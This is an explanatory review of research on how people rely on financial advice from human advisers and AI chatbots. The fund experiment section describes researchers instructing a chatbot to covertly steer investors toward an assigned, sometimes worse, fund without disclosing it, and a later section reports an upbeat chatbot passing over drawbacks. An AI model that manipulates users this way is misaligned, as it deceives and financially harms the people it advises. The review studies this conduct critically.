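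Retention also benefits Vanguard. In the paper's results table, a client's future fees are worth 2.11% of assets with a high-retention adviser and 1.95% with a low-retention one, a gain of about 8%. The researchers also have ties to the company. Greig works there, Utkus did until August 2020, and Rossi is an unpaid consultant there to use its data. These ties are a reason for caution about treating the firm's success in keeping clients as a benefit to the clients, though not a reason to dismiss the quit rates.

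All of the clients studied were in the same fairly good service, so the data show how well advisers keep people in a good product, but not whether they would also keep people in a bad one. Appropriate reliance depends on both. *Trust Busting* gives some reason to worry that advisers would keep people in a bad product. After a large shock to trust in financial advisers, clients who feared theft moved money to banks, but they withdrew less from managers who also offered financial planning, even though planning does not protect against theft. Managers who offered planning may also have differed in other ways.

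Greig and colleagues' model suggests that good advisers could help a poor product keep its clients. The higher *u* that comes with a high-retention adviser is worth about 0.3% of wealth a year. If a firm with such advisers raised its annual fee by 0.3 percentage points, its clients would be about as willing to stay as those with a low-retention adviser and the lower fee. Over 15 years, the increase would reduce the final wealth of the clients paying it by about 4%.

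Confidence would also delay the discovery that a product is bad. Suppose clients expect a service to beat their own investing by a certain margin, but it does worse by the same margin. Under the model's rule for updating beliefs, clients of low-retention advisers would take about 12 years on average to stop expecting an advantage, and clients of high-retention advisers about 20.

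## Experiments that change the advice: the better and the worse index fund

In an online experiment in April and May 2026, Greubel and colleagues had investors choose between two index funds, one of which was certain to pay more. A random draw decided which fund their adviser would promote, so the advice was sometimes bad. The experiment involved only small sums, since deliberately giving Vanguard's clients bad advice about their savings would be unethical.

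### Why one fund always pays more

The two funds track the same index and differ only in their fees. For example, fund A might charge €1 for each purchase and 2% of the final value, while fund B charges €2 for each purchase and 1% of the final value. Each fund is cheaper on one fee, but for an investor who pays in the same amount every period, one of them is always better.

Write *x* for the amount paid in each period, *β* for the purchase fee and *α* for the fee at the end. The investor receives

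(*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) × growth,

where growth depends only on the index and is the same for both funds. The fund with the larger value of (*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) therefore pays more whether the market rises or falls.

| Paid in each period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 49 × 0.98 = 48.02 | 48 × 0.99 = 47.52 | A |
| €100 | 99 × 0.98 = 97.02 | 98 × 0.99 = 97.02 | equal |
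| €200 | 199 × 0.98 = 195.02 | 198 × 0.99 = 196.02 | B |

Fund A is better for small payments because a fixed purchase fee takes a larger share of them. Setting the two expressions equal gives the threshold:

*x* = [*β*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *α*<sub>B</sub>) − *β*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *α*<sub>A</sub>)] / (*α*<sub>A</sub> − *α*<sub>B</sub>) = (1.98 − 0.98) / 0.01 = 100.

The fees in the experiment were larger. Fund A charged 2 units of experimental money per purchase and 9% at the end, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%, so the threshold was about 66.7 units. Investors could have used a shortcut to find the better fund, which was to express the purchase fee as a percentage of the payment and add the fee charged at the end. For a payment of 50 units, this gives 13% for fund A and 15% for fund B.

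### The investors and their advisers

Each investor received 100 units in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They decided how much to put into a fund every period, from 15 to 100 units, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. The index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%. Investors saw the exact fees only after they had fixed the amount, so the researchers knew which fund was better for each person before the advice began.

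The final sample from Prolific included 3,700 people. Of these, 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or banks. There were four main groups of investors:

- 300 had no advice;
- 600 talked to a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers introduced simply as an AI adviser;
- 600 talked to the same chatbot under the label of their bank, and read that the participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on their choice;
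- 600 exchanged messages with a lay human adviser, and read that this person's bonus depended on their choice.

The researchers told the chatbot to steer investors subtly towards the assigned fund and never to mention this commitment. The human advisers and the participants playing the bank earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund.

The investors had much less at stake than people choosing a fund for their retirement. Under the payment rule, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested all 100 units about 6 pence on average, and someone who invested 50 units about 3 pence. Some may therefore have accepted the advice to save themselves the effort of comparing fees. People saving for retirement have more reason to compare them, though they may not know how.

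### Both kinds of advice worked

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points (standard error 3.5) when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points (standard error 3.6) when it promoted the worse one. The table shows how often investors chose the fund their adviser promoted.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the worse fund when the adviser promoted it |
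|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 64.8% |
| Lay human | 80.1% | 51.2% |
| Professional human | 82.2% | 61.6% |
| None (share choosing that fund unprompted) | 63.7% | 36.3% |

Lay advisers also swayed investors toward whichever fund they promoted, but less than the bank's chatbot did. Investors advised by the chatbot chose correctly 9.9 points more often than those advised by lay advisers when the advice promoted the better fund, and 13.6 points less often when it promoted the worse one.

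None of the advisers clearly helped investors tell the two funds apart. Without advice, the better fund was 27.4 points more popular than the worse one. The gap between following right and wrong advice was 21.6 points with the neutral chatbot, 25.2 with the bank's chatbot and 28.9 with lay advisers. These differences could be due to chance.

If errors occurred at random, as they did here, the neutral chatbot would need to promote the better fund about 56% of the time to improve on no advice. At 90% accuracy, investors would choose correctly about 85% of the time with the bank's chatbot and 77% with a human lay adviser. At 40% accuracy, they would choose correctly about 57% of the time with the chatbot and 61% with the lay adviser, because the lay adviser is less persuasive.

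The researchers ran the groups on different days, so these comparisons are less reliable than if everyone had been randomly assigned at once. For example, 54% of investors with lay advisers came from Europe, compared with 37% of those without advice. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. Within each group, the researchers randomized which fund to promote, so the evidence that investors followed both kinds of advice is stronger than the evidence on which adviser they followed most.

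A smaller group of 200 investors talked to people who said they worked as financial advisers. These professionals were more persuasive than lay advisers and less persuasive than the chatbots in both directions, but neither difference from the chatbots was statistically significant at the 5% level. The study is therefore good evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive than lay advisers, but weak evidence that they were more persuasive than professionals. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that AI was more persuasive than "human financial advisers" without mentioning that most of them were lay people.

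### Disclosing the bank's interest

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but found no evidence that they were. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better fund with the bank label and 34.4% without it. The standard error of that difference is 4.0 percentage points, so the label might have protected up to about nine investors in a hundred, far fewer than the bad advice harmed.

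The disclosure was vague, however. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund would earn it or how much it was worth. They had reason to suspect the advice but couldn't tell whether it was biased towards the worse fund. The bank's name may also have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy and offset some of the suspicion. No group saw the name without the disclosure, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A warning such as "the bank earns more if you choose fund B" might work better.

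A shopping experiment suggests that clearer labels may not help much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose products with either a chatbot or an ordinary search page. When the chatbot promoted sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% using ordinary search and 26.8% when a chatbot only listed them first. Explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. But a sponsored product may suit the shopper, so this experiment is weaker evidence that people followed bad advice.

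### Who resisted bad advice

Without advice, 87.7% of investors who put at least 67 units into the fund chose correctly, compared with 28.1% of those who invested less. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund to people who invested at least 67 units, about 48% chose correctly. These larger investors also scored higher on financial literacy, so Greubel and colleagues question whether financial literacy is enough to protect people from biased AI advice.

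Many of the larger investors may have chosen the better fund by rule of thumb, though. Fund B had the lower percentage fee and was the better fund for anyone investing at least 67 units. It was the worse fund for smaller investors, but 71.9% of them chose it. People seem to have favoured the lower percentage fee regardless of how much they invested. If so, the chatbots' advice often led people to abandon a rule of thumb that happened to give the right answer, which is less surprising than if they had abandoned a careful calculation.

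The study's regressions suggest that knowledge offered some protection against bad advice. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, each additional correct answer on a four-question literacy test was associated with about five more correct choices per hundred. There was no similar pattern when they promoted the better fund. Investors also resisted bad advice more often when the worse fund was more expensive for them, with about six more correct choices per hundred for every 10 units between the amount invested and the threshold. Neither literacy nor the amount invested was randomly assigned, so other differences between investors may explain these patterns.

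### Why the chatbots were more persuasive

The researchers attribute the chatbots' advantage partly to better arguments. Most investors sent only one message, to chatbots and people alike, so longer conversations were not the reason. The chatbots mentioned the fees in 90.8% of conversations and the human advisers in 80.5%. The human advisers also used more irrelevant arguments. In 47 of the 600 conversations with lay advisers, the adviser appealed to returns or performance, although both funds tracked the same index.

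These differences in argument did not explain the gap in persuasiveness, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation from 1 to 9 for how persuasive the adviser was. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for this rating reduced the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 after also adjusting for features such as tone and length.

This analysis reveals little about the cause, because a persuasiveness rating can predict persuasion without identifying what made the messages persuasive. Another limitation is that GPT-5 mini rated messages it had written, although Claude Haiku 4.5, another company's model, gave similar results. Investors knew whether their adviser was a person or an AI, and the researchers acknowledge that this label could explain part of the difference. Showing the same messages under both labels would help settle this.

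### Screening for the worse product

Greubel and colleagues propose that firms screen recommendations for dominated products. If two available products offer equivalent benefits and one never pays more than the other, a firm should not recommend the inferior one unless it documents something about the client that reverses the ranking. The researchers also want firms to record their recommendations and the alternatives they considered. In the European Union, firms may not give staff incentives to recommend one investment when another would better meet the client's needs. The researchers ask regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product.

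In the University of Bayreuth press release, Herweg adds that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should be required to align advice with customers' interests and to have it monitored and audited.

The screen looks practical for simple products like these. The researchers had asked GPT-5 mini 1,000 times to identify the better fund without telling it to promote either, and it was right 99% of the time. The bad advice therefore came from the instructions, not a lack of ability, and a second, neutral query could have caught almost all of it. But many bad recommendations would pass the screen, because a fund can be unsuitable for a client without being dominated by anything else on offer.

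The researchers also suggest using low customer satisfaction to trigger an audit. This would probably catch much less. On a five-point scale, investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, so even those who received bad advice were fairly satisfied.

### Pension advice without a right answer

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on a choice with no single right answer. The participants were 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. In spring 2024, they divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw a recommendation from an AI and could then revise their choice. They received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won based on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

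The researchers randomly assigned participants one of two recommendations. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 60% into high-risk products, and the conservative one, from GPT-4o, put in 20%. Both models received the same product information. Half of the participants in each group also read a short rationale.

To measure how much of the difference reached people's portfolios, the researchers gave each portfolio a position on a line between the two recommendations:

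position = (*A* − *C*) · (*p* − *C*) / |*A* − *C*|².

Here *p*, *A* and *C* list the share of each of the eleven products in the participant's portfolio, the aggressive recommendation and the conservative recommendation. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The conservative recommendation scores 0, the aggressive one scores 1 and an even mix of the two scores 0.5.

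After adjusting for where participants started, those who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up 0.368 further along the line than those who saw the conservative one (95% interval 0.303 to 0.433). The difference between the two groups' portfolios was therefore about 37% of the difference between the recommendations. Compared with the conservative advice, the aggressive advice raised the share in high-risk products by 13.7 percentage points. It also raised expected returns and risk, but did not detectably change the return per unit of risk.

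The figure was 32% without a rationale and 41% with one. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Overall, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and those who did made, on average, about half the recommended change.

Some people kept to their own plans because they overrated them. In a survey after the task, 27% said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may also have overrated their portfolios afterwards to justify ignoring the advice.

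Choi and colleagues measured reliance rather than accuracy, since either recommendation could suit a particular saver. But which one a participant saw had nothing to do with their circumstances, and it still changed how much risk they took. The recommendations also depended partly on chance. When the researchers asked each model the same question 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o gave its most common one 16 times. A saver who asked twice could have received quite different advice. Newer models may be more consistent, and a firm can check this by asking them its own customers' questions repeatedly.

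### The missing human reviewer

Neither experiment included AI advice that a human had reviewed. The human advisers in Bayreuth worked without the chatbot, and the Korean participants had only the AI. The closest test is the Canadian trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, which varied the quality of the suggestion as well as its source. Some participants received a sound suggestion for their age, time horizon and attitude to risk, and others received an unsound one. The table shows the suggested share in equities and the average share participants chose.

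| Investor profile | Chosen without advice | Sound suggestion | Chosen after it | Unsound suggestion | Chosen after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 57% | 80% | 63% | 15% | 50% |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| Conservative | 35% | 20% | 28% | 75% | 45% |

With or without advice, participants' final choices were much closer to the sound suggestions than to the unsound ones. Compared with the choices of people who had no advice, sound suggestions changed the share in equities by six or seven percentage points and unsound ones by six to ten. The unsound suggestions were further from what people chose on their own, so participants gave them somewhat less weight. The comparison is approximate because the groups with sound suggestions took part about three months before the others.

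The trial found no significant evidence that the effect of the source depended on whether the suggestion was sound. Participants were therefore not clearly more or less selective when the suggestion was attributed to a person using an AI tool than when it was attributed to an AI alone. But that person was fictitious and had not reviewed anything, so the trial tested only the effect of saying that a person was involved.

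It is hard to predict how the Bayreuth chatbot would have performed with a human reviewer. Yang and colleagues found that customers followed advice more when a banker was involved, but in Bayreuth the chatbots persuaded more people than lay advisers did. This may be because the savings bank's AI gave only a recommendation and a risk rating, while the chatbot could give arguments for its advice. A banker's involvement may add less to advice that is already persuasive.

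Correcting the chatbot's errors, however, would have helped a great deal. Investors chose the better fund 87.2% of the time when the neutral chatbot's advice was right and 34.4% of the time when it was wrong. For every ten wrong recommendations a reviewer corrected, about five more investors would have chosen the better fund, assuming they found the corrected advice as persuasive as the original.

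## Whether clients can tell good advisers from bad ones

Investors in the Bayreuth experiment consulted their adviser only once, so they had no record to learn from. A client who sees the same adviser for years, and has some way of finding out when the advice was wrong, might notice that it often is and stop following it. The client's reliance would then be more appropriate, even if the client could not judge each recommendation.

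### Getting the easy questions right

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *First Impressions Matter*, studied how people judge human advisers. Participants watched videos of two actors playing financial advisers, who gave opposite recommendations on each of four topics, and chose which one to follow each time. People more often followed advisers who gave good advice first and bad advice later.

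An earlier draft, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues' *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (2014), reports that 240 other Australians judged each recommendation separately before the main experiment. The ranges in the table cover the two orders in which people saw the good and bad advice.

| Topic | Called the good advice good | Called the bad advice good |
|---|---|---|
| Paying off a credit card before saving | 91–92% | 18–20% |
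| Merging several pension accounts | 92–94% | 30–31% |
| Spreading money across many shares | 78–80% | 33–38% |
| Choosing the index fund with the lowest fee | 66–67% | 38–48% |

These are close to the two rates that define appropriate reliance. They differ by over 70 percentage points for credit card debt but only about 24 for fund fees. In the main experiment, 1,274 people compared the two advisers directly and chose the good advice 83% of the time. Real clients often hear only one recommendation, so the table may better show how well they would judge it.

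After the fourth topic, participants rated the advisers. Some advisers had given good advice on only two of the four topics, and their ratings depended on which two. Participants rated those who were right on the easy topics (debt and pension accounts) about as trustworthy, competent and professional as advisers who were always right. Those who were right on the hard topics got lower trust ratings than any advisers except those who were always wrong.

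It is partly reasonable to judge an adviser by their advice on easy topics. A client who can't judge advice on fund fees has to judge the adviser on something else, and an adviser who gets credit card debt wrong probably isn't competent. But advisers who began with good advice on an easy topic also got better ratings than those who began with bad advice, even when the overall mix of good and bad advice was similar.

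Credentials had a smaller effect. The researchers gave some advisers the label "Certified Financial Planner", independently of the quality of their advice. In the first choice, lacking the label reduced an adviser's chance of being chosen by about five percentage points. People are also poor at telling real credentials from invented ones. When the researchers asked which of 11 titles suggested good or bad advice, Certified Financial Planner came first with a net score of 305. "Master Financial Planner", which the researchers had made up, came second with 236, and the next best real title scored 22.

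Bateman told UNSW BusinessThink, in *Financial advice*, that the study shows such manipulation is possible, not that advisers do it. Real meetings provide some evidence that clients trust advisers who don't deserve it. In a study by Australia's financial regulator, described in the 2014 draft, over 80% of consumers trusted the adviser they had met, although only 5% had received advice objectively rated as good.

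### How unclear advice builds trust

Why would a client's trust survive bad advice on a hard topic? Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, tested one explanation with 2,003 new participants. Suppose a client believes with probability *λ* that an adviser is good. Good advisers give good advice with probability *s*, and bad advisers give bad advice with the same probability. After hearing advice that is clearly good, the client should raise the belief to

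*s* × *λ* / [*s* × *λ* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *λ*)].

The researchers set *s* to 0.75, so each clearly good recommendation triples the odds that the adviser is good. If the client can't tell whether a recommendation is good, their belief about the adviser shouldn't change. A client with confirmation bias instead counts unclear advice as good if they already favour the adviser, and as bad if they don't.

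This has large effects after only a few meetings. If two biased clients hear the same four unclear recommendations, one who starts out 60% sure that the adviser is good will end up 99% sure, and one who starts at 40% will end at 1%, though neither has learned anything about the quality of the advice.

The researchers estimated that 63% of participants updated their beliefs in the biased way. A model that included this bias fitted participants' choices better than one without it, even for 100 participants set aside for testing. The 63% estimate is rough because the model sorts everyone into one of two extreme types and infers from their choices which topics they found unclear.

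Participants also seemed to rely more on credentials when they were unsure. Certified advisers led uncertified ones by 2.6 percentage points on the easy topics and 5 points on the hard ones. Participants chose correctly 79% of the time overall but only 64% of the time on fund fees, where guessing would have scored 50%.

### A cheerful chatbot and a cautious one

A firm can change a chatbot adviser's manner by rewriting its instructions. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested two chatbot personalities in the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as someone who wanted steady dividends. A chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares, which the participant ranked. The researchers calculated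 the correlation between each ranking and one based on a financial expert's scores, where 1 means the two rankings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated.

The study of personality had usable data from 31 participants, who each tried both versions of the adviser. One version was extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other was conscientious and more anxious. The table shows the average results, with ratings from 1 to 7.

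| Measure | Extroverted | Conscientious | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | not reported |
| Overall satisfaction | 5.58 | 5.27 | 0.18 |
| Emotional trust | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.60 |
| Trust in competence | 6.08 | 5.96 | 0.54 |
| Willingness to use the adviser | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |

Takayanagi and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that people were more satisfied with the extroverted chatbot and had more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. The difference in satisfaction could easily be due to chance. The difference in emotional trust was significant only among participants whose preferences both versions of the chatbot had recorded well (5.24 against 4.71, *p* = 0.034). It would not remain significant after a strict correction for the seven questions asked, although the difference in willingness to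 use the adviser would.

It is also uncertain whether the extroverted chatbot's advice was worse. The researchers judged the advice by how participants ranked the four shares afterwards, which is a noisy measure. If everyone had ranked at random, a gap of this size would have appeared about one time in three. The difference could still be real, because the extroverted chatbot used more positive language, and the researchers' reading of the conversations suggests that it passed over serious drawbacks.

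Another comparison in the same study provides better evidence that people don't notice quality. In it, 29 participants tried one chatbot that used the preferences it had recorded and another that ignored them. When the first chatbot had recorded most preferences correctly, the correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the second. Yet participants rated the two almost equally for understanding their needs (5.90 and 5.76). When the first chatbot had recorded the preferences badly, the correlation was −0.23, so the chatbot may have steered people towards the wrong shares.

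Participants were acting out someone else's preferences, and people might be quicker to notice when an adviser misunderstands their own. A human could still improve the advice at this stage. A financial expert who interviewed participants with the same instructions captured 85% of the investors' preferences, compared with 70% for the chatbots, but did only nine interviews. The ratings suggest that clients might not notice the improvement.

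### An assistant that is always wrong

If people can't tell good advice from bad as they hear it, they may still learn from an adviser's record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, and could change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and on the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

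The table shows how often participants ended up with the chatbot's answer to the fifth question. They learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment, but never in the second. In both, the fifth question was one they had been unsure about. In the third experiment, they had already answered it correctly and confidently, so anyone who followed the chatbot made a mistake.

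| Chatbot's earlier record | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and correct, with feedback | Sure and correct, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, how often the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people followed its advice. With feedback, people learned, but not very fast. In the first experiment, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with on the first question and 35% on the fourth. In the third experiment, the figures were 61% and 42%, though that decline could be due to chance. People lost trust sooner when an assistant that was always wrong gave its answer without a conversation. The share who followed it fell from 29% to 4%. A chatbot's arguments may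 distract people from how often it has been wrong.

Feedback on the chatbot's earlier answers did not help participants spot its one mistake. Those who had seen it answer four questions correctly followed its wrong answer to the fifth 67% of the time, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. The feedback gave them good reason to trust the chatbot, but that trust led them to rely on it too much when it was wrong.

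Participants without feedback noticed some errors. On the first four questions of the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they seem not to have concluded that a chatbot was unreliable after rejecting its answers, since they followed it just as often later. A client might similarly refuse one odd investment recommendation and go on trusting the adviser who made it.

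The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. People followed the AI's last answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. If clients learn less from a person's record than from an AI's, having a banker deliver the AI's advice could make bad advice harder to discover. But the human advisers were other participants, who often had to defend answers they didn't understand. Their weak explanations may have offset the effect of a good record, which might help a professional adviser more.

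These experiments probably somewhat understate how well people learn, because participants earned nothing for correct answers and the chatbots were set up to persuade them. But few clients find out clearly, within minutes, whether each recommendation was good.

### One visible mistake

People can react strongly when they see an adviser make an error. In an experiment reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, 157 people planned their courses with a university adviser in a simulated session. In some sessions, the adviser at first missed an invalid course, then caught the mistake by checking a rule book, by asking an AI to check, or through an alert from an AI that monitored the session automatically. Every session ended with a valid schedule.

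Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

| How the adviser worked | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Asked the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

A single mistake clearly reduced people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to return. The decline was smaller when an AI was involved, but that difference could be due to chance. The adviser's performance therefore mattered more than how the AI was built into the session. People seemed to hold the human responsible even when the AI caught the mistake.

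This is evidence that clients' trust in a human adviser depends on performance. However, participants had no way of checking the schedule themselves, and learned of the mistake only because the adviser or the AI pointed it out. Clients may therefore trust a bank less if its reviewers openly correct the AI or each other than if they make the same corrections out of sight, or make none. Course planning also has firm rules, so everyone could agree that there had been a mistake, which is less often the case with investment advice.

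### What investment results can teach a client

In these experiments, people learned about an adviser when they saw the adviser's errors soon after the advice, and when they could compare advice with results several times. Long-term investors rarely get either. Agnew and colleagues point out that people rarely choose a mortgage or a retirement investment, and often wait a long time to see the result. Even then, a client can't easily separate the adviser's skill from luck.

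Suppose an adviser's portfolios earn one percentage point a year less than a suitable index fund, on average, and the yearly difference varies with a standard deviation of five points. If the years are independent, the average difference over *T* years has a standard error of 5/√*T* points. For the shortfall to be twice its standard error, the client would need

*T* = (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years.

After ten years, about one client in four would find that the adviser had beaten the index fund. Most clients don't make this comparison. They see whether their savings grew, which depends mainly on the market, so a poor adviser can look good while share prices rise.

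Other kinds of financial advice are easier to learn from.

| Advice | When the client can find out | What could mislead the client |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off a credit card before saving | On the next few statements | Very little |
| Choose the cheaper of two equivalent funds | Immediately, from the fees | Believing that a higher fee buys a better fund |
| Invest in a personal loan | Often after three to five years | Luck, since a good loan can default |
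| Hold 80% of a pension in shares | After decades | The market, and not knowing how other choices would have turned out |

Clients can check advice about fund fees without seeing investment results, yet this was the topic on which Agnew and colleagues' participants did worst. Immediately available information helps only if the client knows how to use it. A short explanation that equivalent index funds hold the same shares might therefore do more for appropriate reliance than years of experience with an adviser.

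Frequent use helps clients judge an adviser if they learn whether the advice was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about their budget every week will probably notice when it adds up their spending wrongly. They may learn little about the quality of its pension advice, yet trust that advice more because the budgets were correct. Similarly, if a banker explains things clearly and handles simple requests well while an AI chooses the investments, the client could come to trust the AI's choices because of the banker's work on easier tasks. No experiment described here tested this directly, but Agnew and colleagues' results give reason to expect it.

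## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's errors

Clients who can't judge advice themselves may still be right to trust it more when a banker has reviewed it, if bankers correct more of the AI's recommendations than they make worse. The savings bank study offers some evidence on this, because Yang and colleagues recorded what the bankers did with the AI's output before any customer saw the advice.

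### What the bankers changed

In September 2021, the 27 bankers each judged ten loans before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. Their judgments moved towards the AI's, but their final risk ratings still differed from its ratings by an average of 0.93 steps on the seven-step scale, and their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. They never saw the AI's recommendation, so they may not always have known when theirs differed from it.

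The bankers' final recommendations were right three percentage points less often than the AI's (*p* = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say "does not compromise the quality of the advice", which is too strong, because the gap could reflect either chance or a real loss of quality. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −8 to +2 points.

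To show that the two kinds of advice were equally good, the researchers would have had to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If they had set that limit at two points in either direction, they would have needed at least 150 bankers judging ten loans each. Even the interval above is probably too narrow, because all the bankers judged loans from the same pool, and a few unusual loans could have misled many of them.

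The result is no evidence of improvement either. The estimate is negative, and the interval leaves room for only a small gain.

There were only two possible recommendations, so whenever the bankers and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 30 recommendations in 100, and the bankers got three fewer right overall, so the bankers must have been right in about 13.5 of those disagreements and the AI in about 16.5. The bankers were therefore right in about 45% of disagreements (37% to 53%, based on the interval above). Review improves this kind of advice only if that figure is above 50%.

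The bankers did correct many of the AI's errors. If the AI was right on 70% of the loans, as it was on the ten that customers later saw, then per 100 loans the bankers corrected 13.5 of its 30 errors (45%) and wrongly overrode 16.5 of its 70 correct recommendations (24%). They overrode wrong recommendations nearly twice as often as right ones, which is better than chance. Their changes still didn't improve overall accuracy, because the AI made more than twice as many right recommendations as wrong ones. A bank that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would conclude that review was working well.

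### Why reviewers accept wrong output

Reviewers can fail by accepting too much or by overriding too much. The first failure is automation bias, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when a loan reviewer passes along a recommendation to invest that they would have rejected on their own. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the system did not flag, such as an implausible income.

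Limited attention partly explains why reviewers miss errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. They argued that people with several things to do pay less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling, and skip their own checks most often when their mental workload is high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people may overlook signs of an error or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own.

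A good track record also weakens the reason to check. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a reviewer who can either accept the AI's output or make an effort to find the right answer. A simplified version of the reviewer's rule is to check only if

chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting an error > cost of checking.

Suppose correcting an error is worth 1 to the reviewer, checking takes effort equivalent to 0.2, and checking always reveals the right answer. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and every final decision is correct. If a better AI is wrong 15% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and only 85% of final decisions are correct, fewer than with the weaker AI. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI's certainty varies by case, and the combined accuracy of AI and reviewer first falls and then rises as the AI improves, because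 a perfect AI needs no checking.

The same rule applies to workload and shared responsibility. A busy reviewer might put the effort of checking at 0.3, and then would not check even the AI that is wrong 25% of the time. A reviewer who expects to bear only half the blame for a mistake might value correcting it at 0.5. At a 25% error rate, checking is then worth 0.125 to them, which is less than the original effort of 0.2. Adding a second reviewer could therefore make the first less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

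It is less clear how often this happens to professionals at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as in all four studies that found no automation bias. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how readily a banker would accept a bad loan rating, although studies of experts and of online workers also differ in other ways.

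### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 job applications for a software engineering post. He built the applications from an international survey that included a mathematics test, so each applicant had a correct answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three versions, and those with AI knew roughly how accurate it was. All the recruiters received feedback on 12 practice applications, then judged the other 32 without it.

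The table shows results for the 32 applications, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Recruiter's final accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which fits the idea that people check less when the AI is better. The paper's main claim, that the better AI led to less accurate decisions, has less support. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI scored higher on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident they were, but the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.05 to 0.06).

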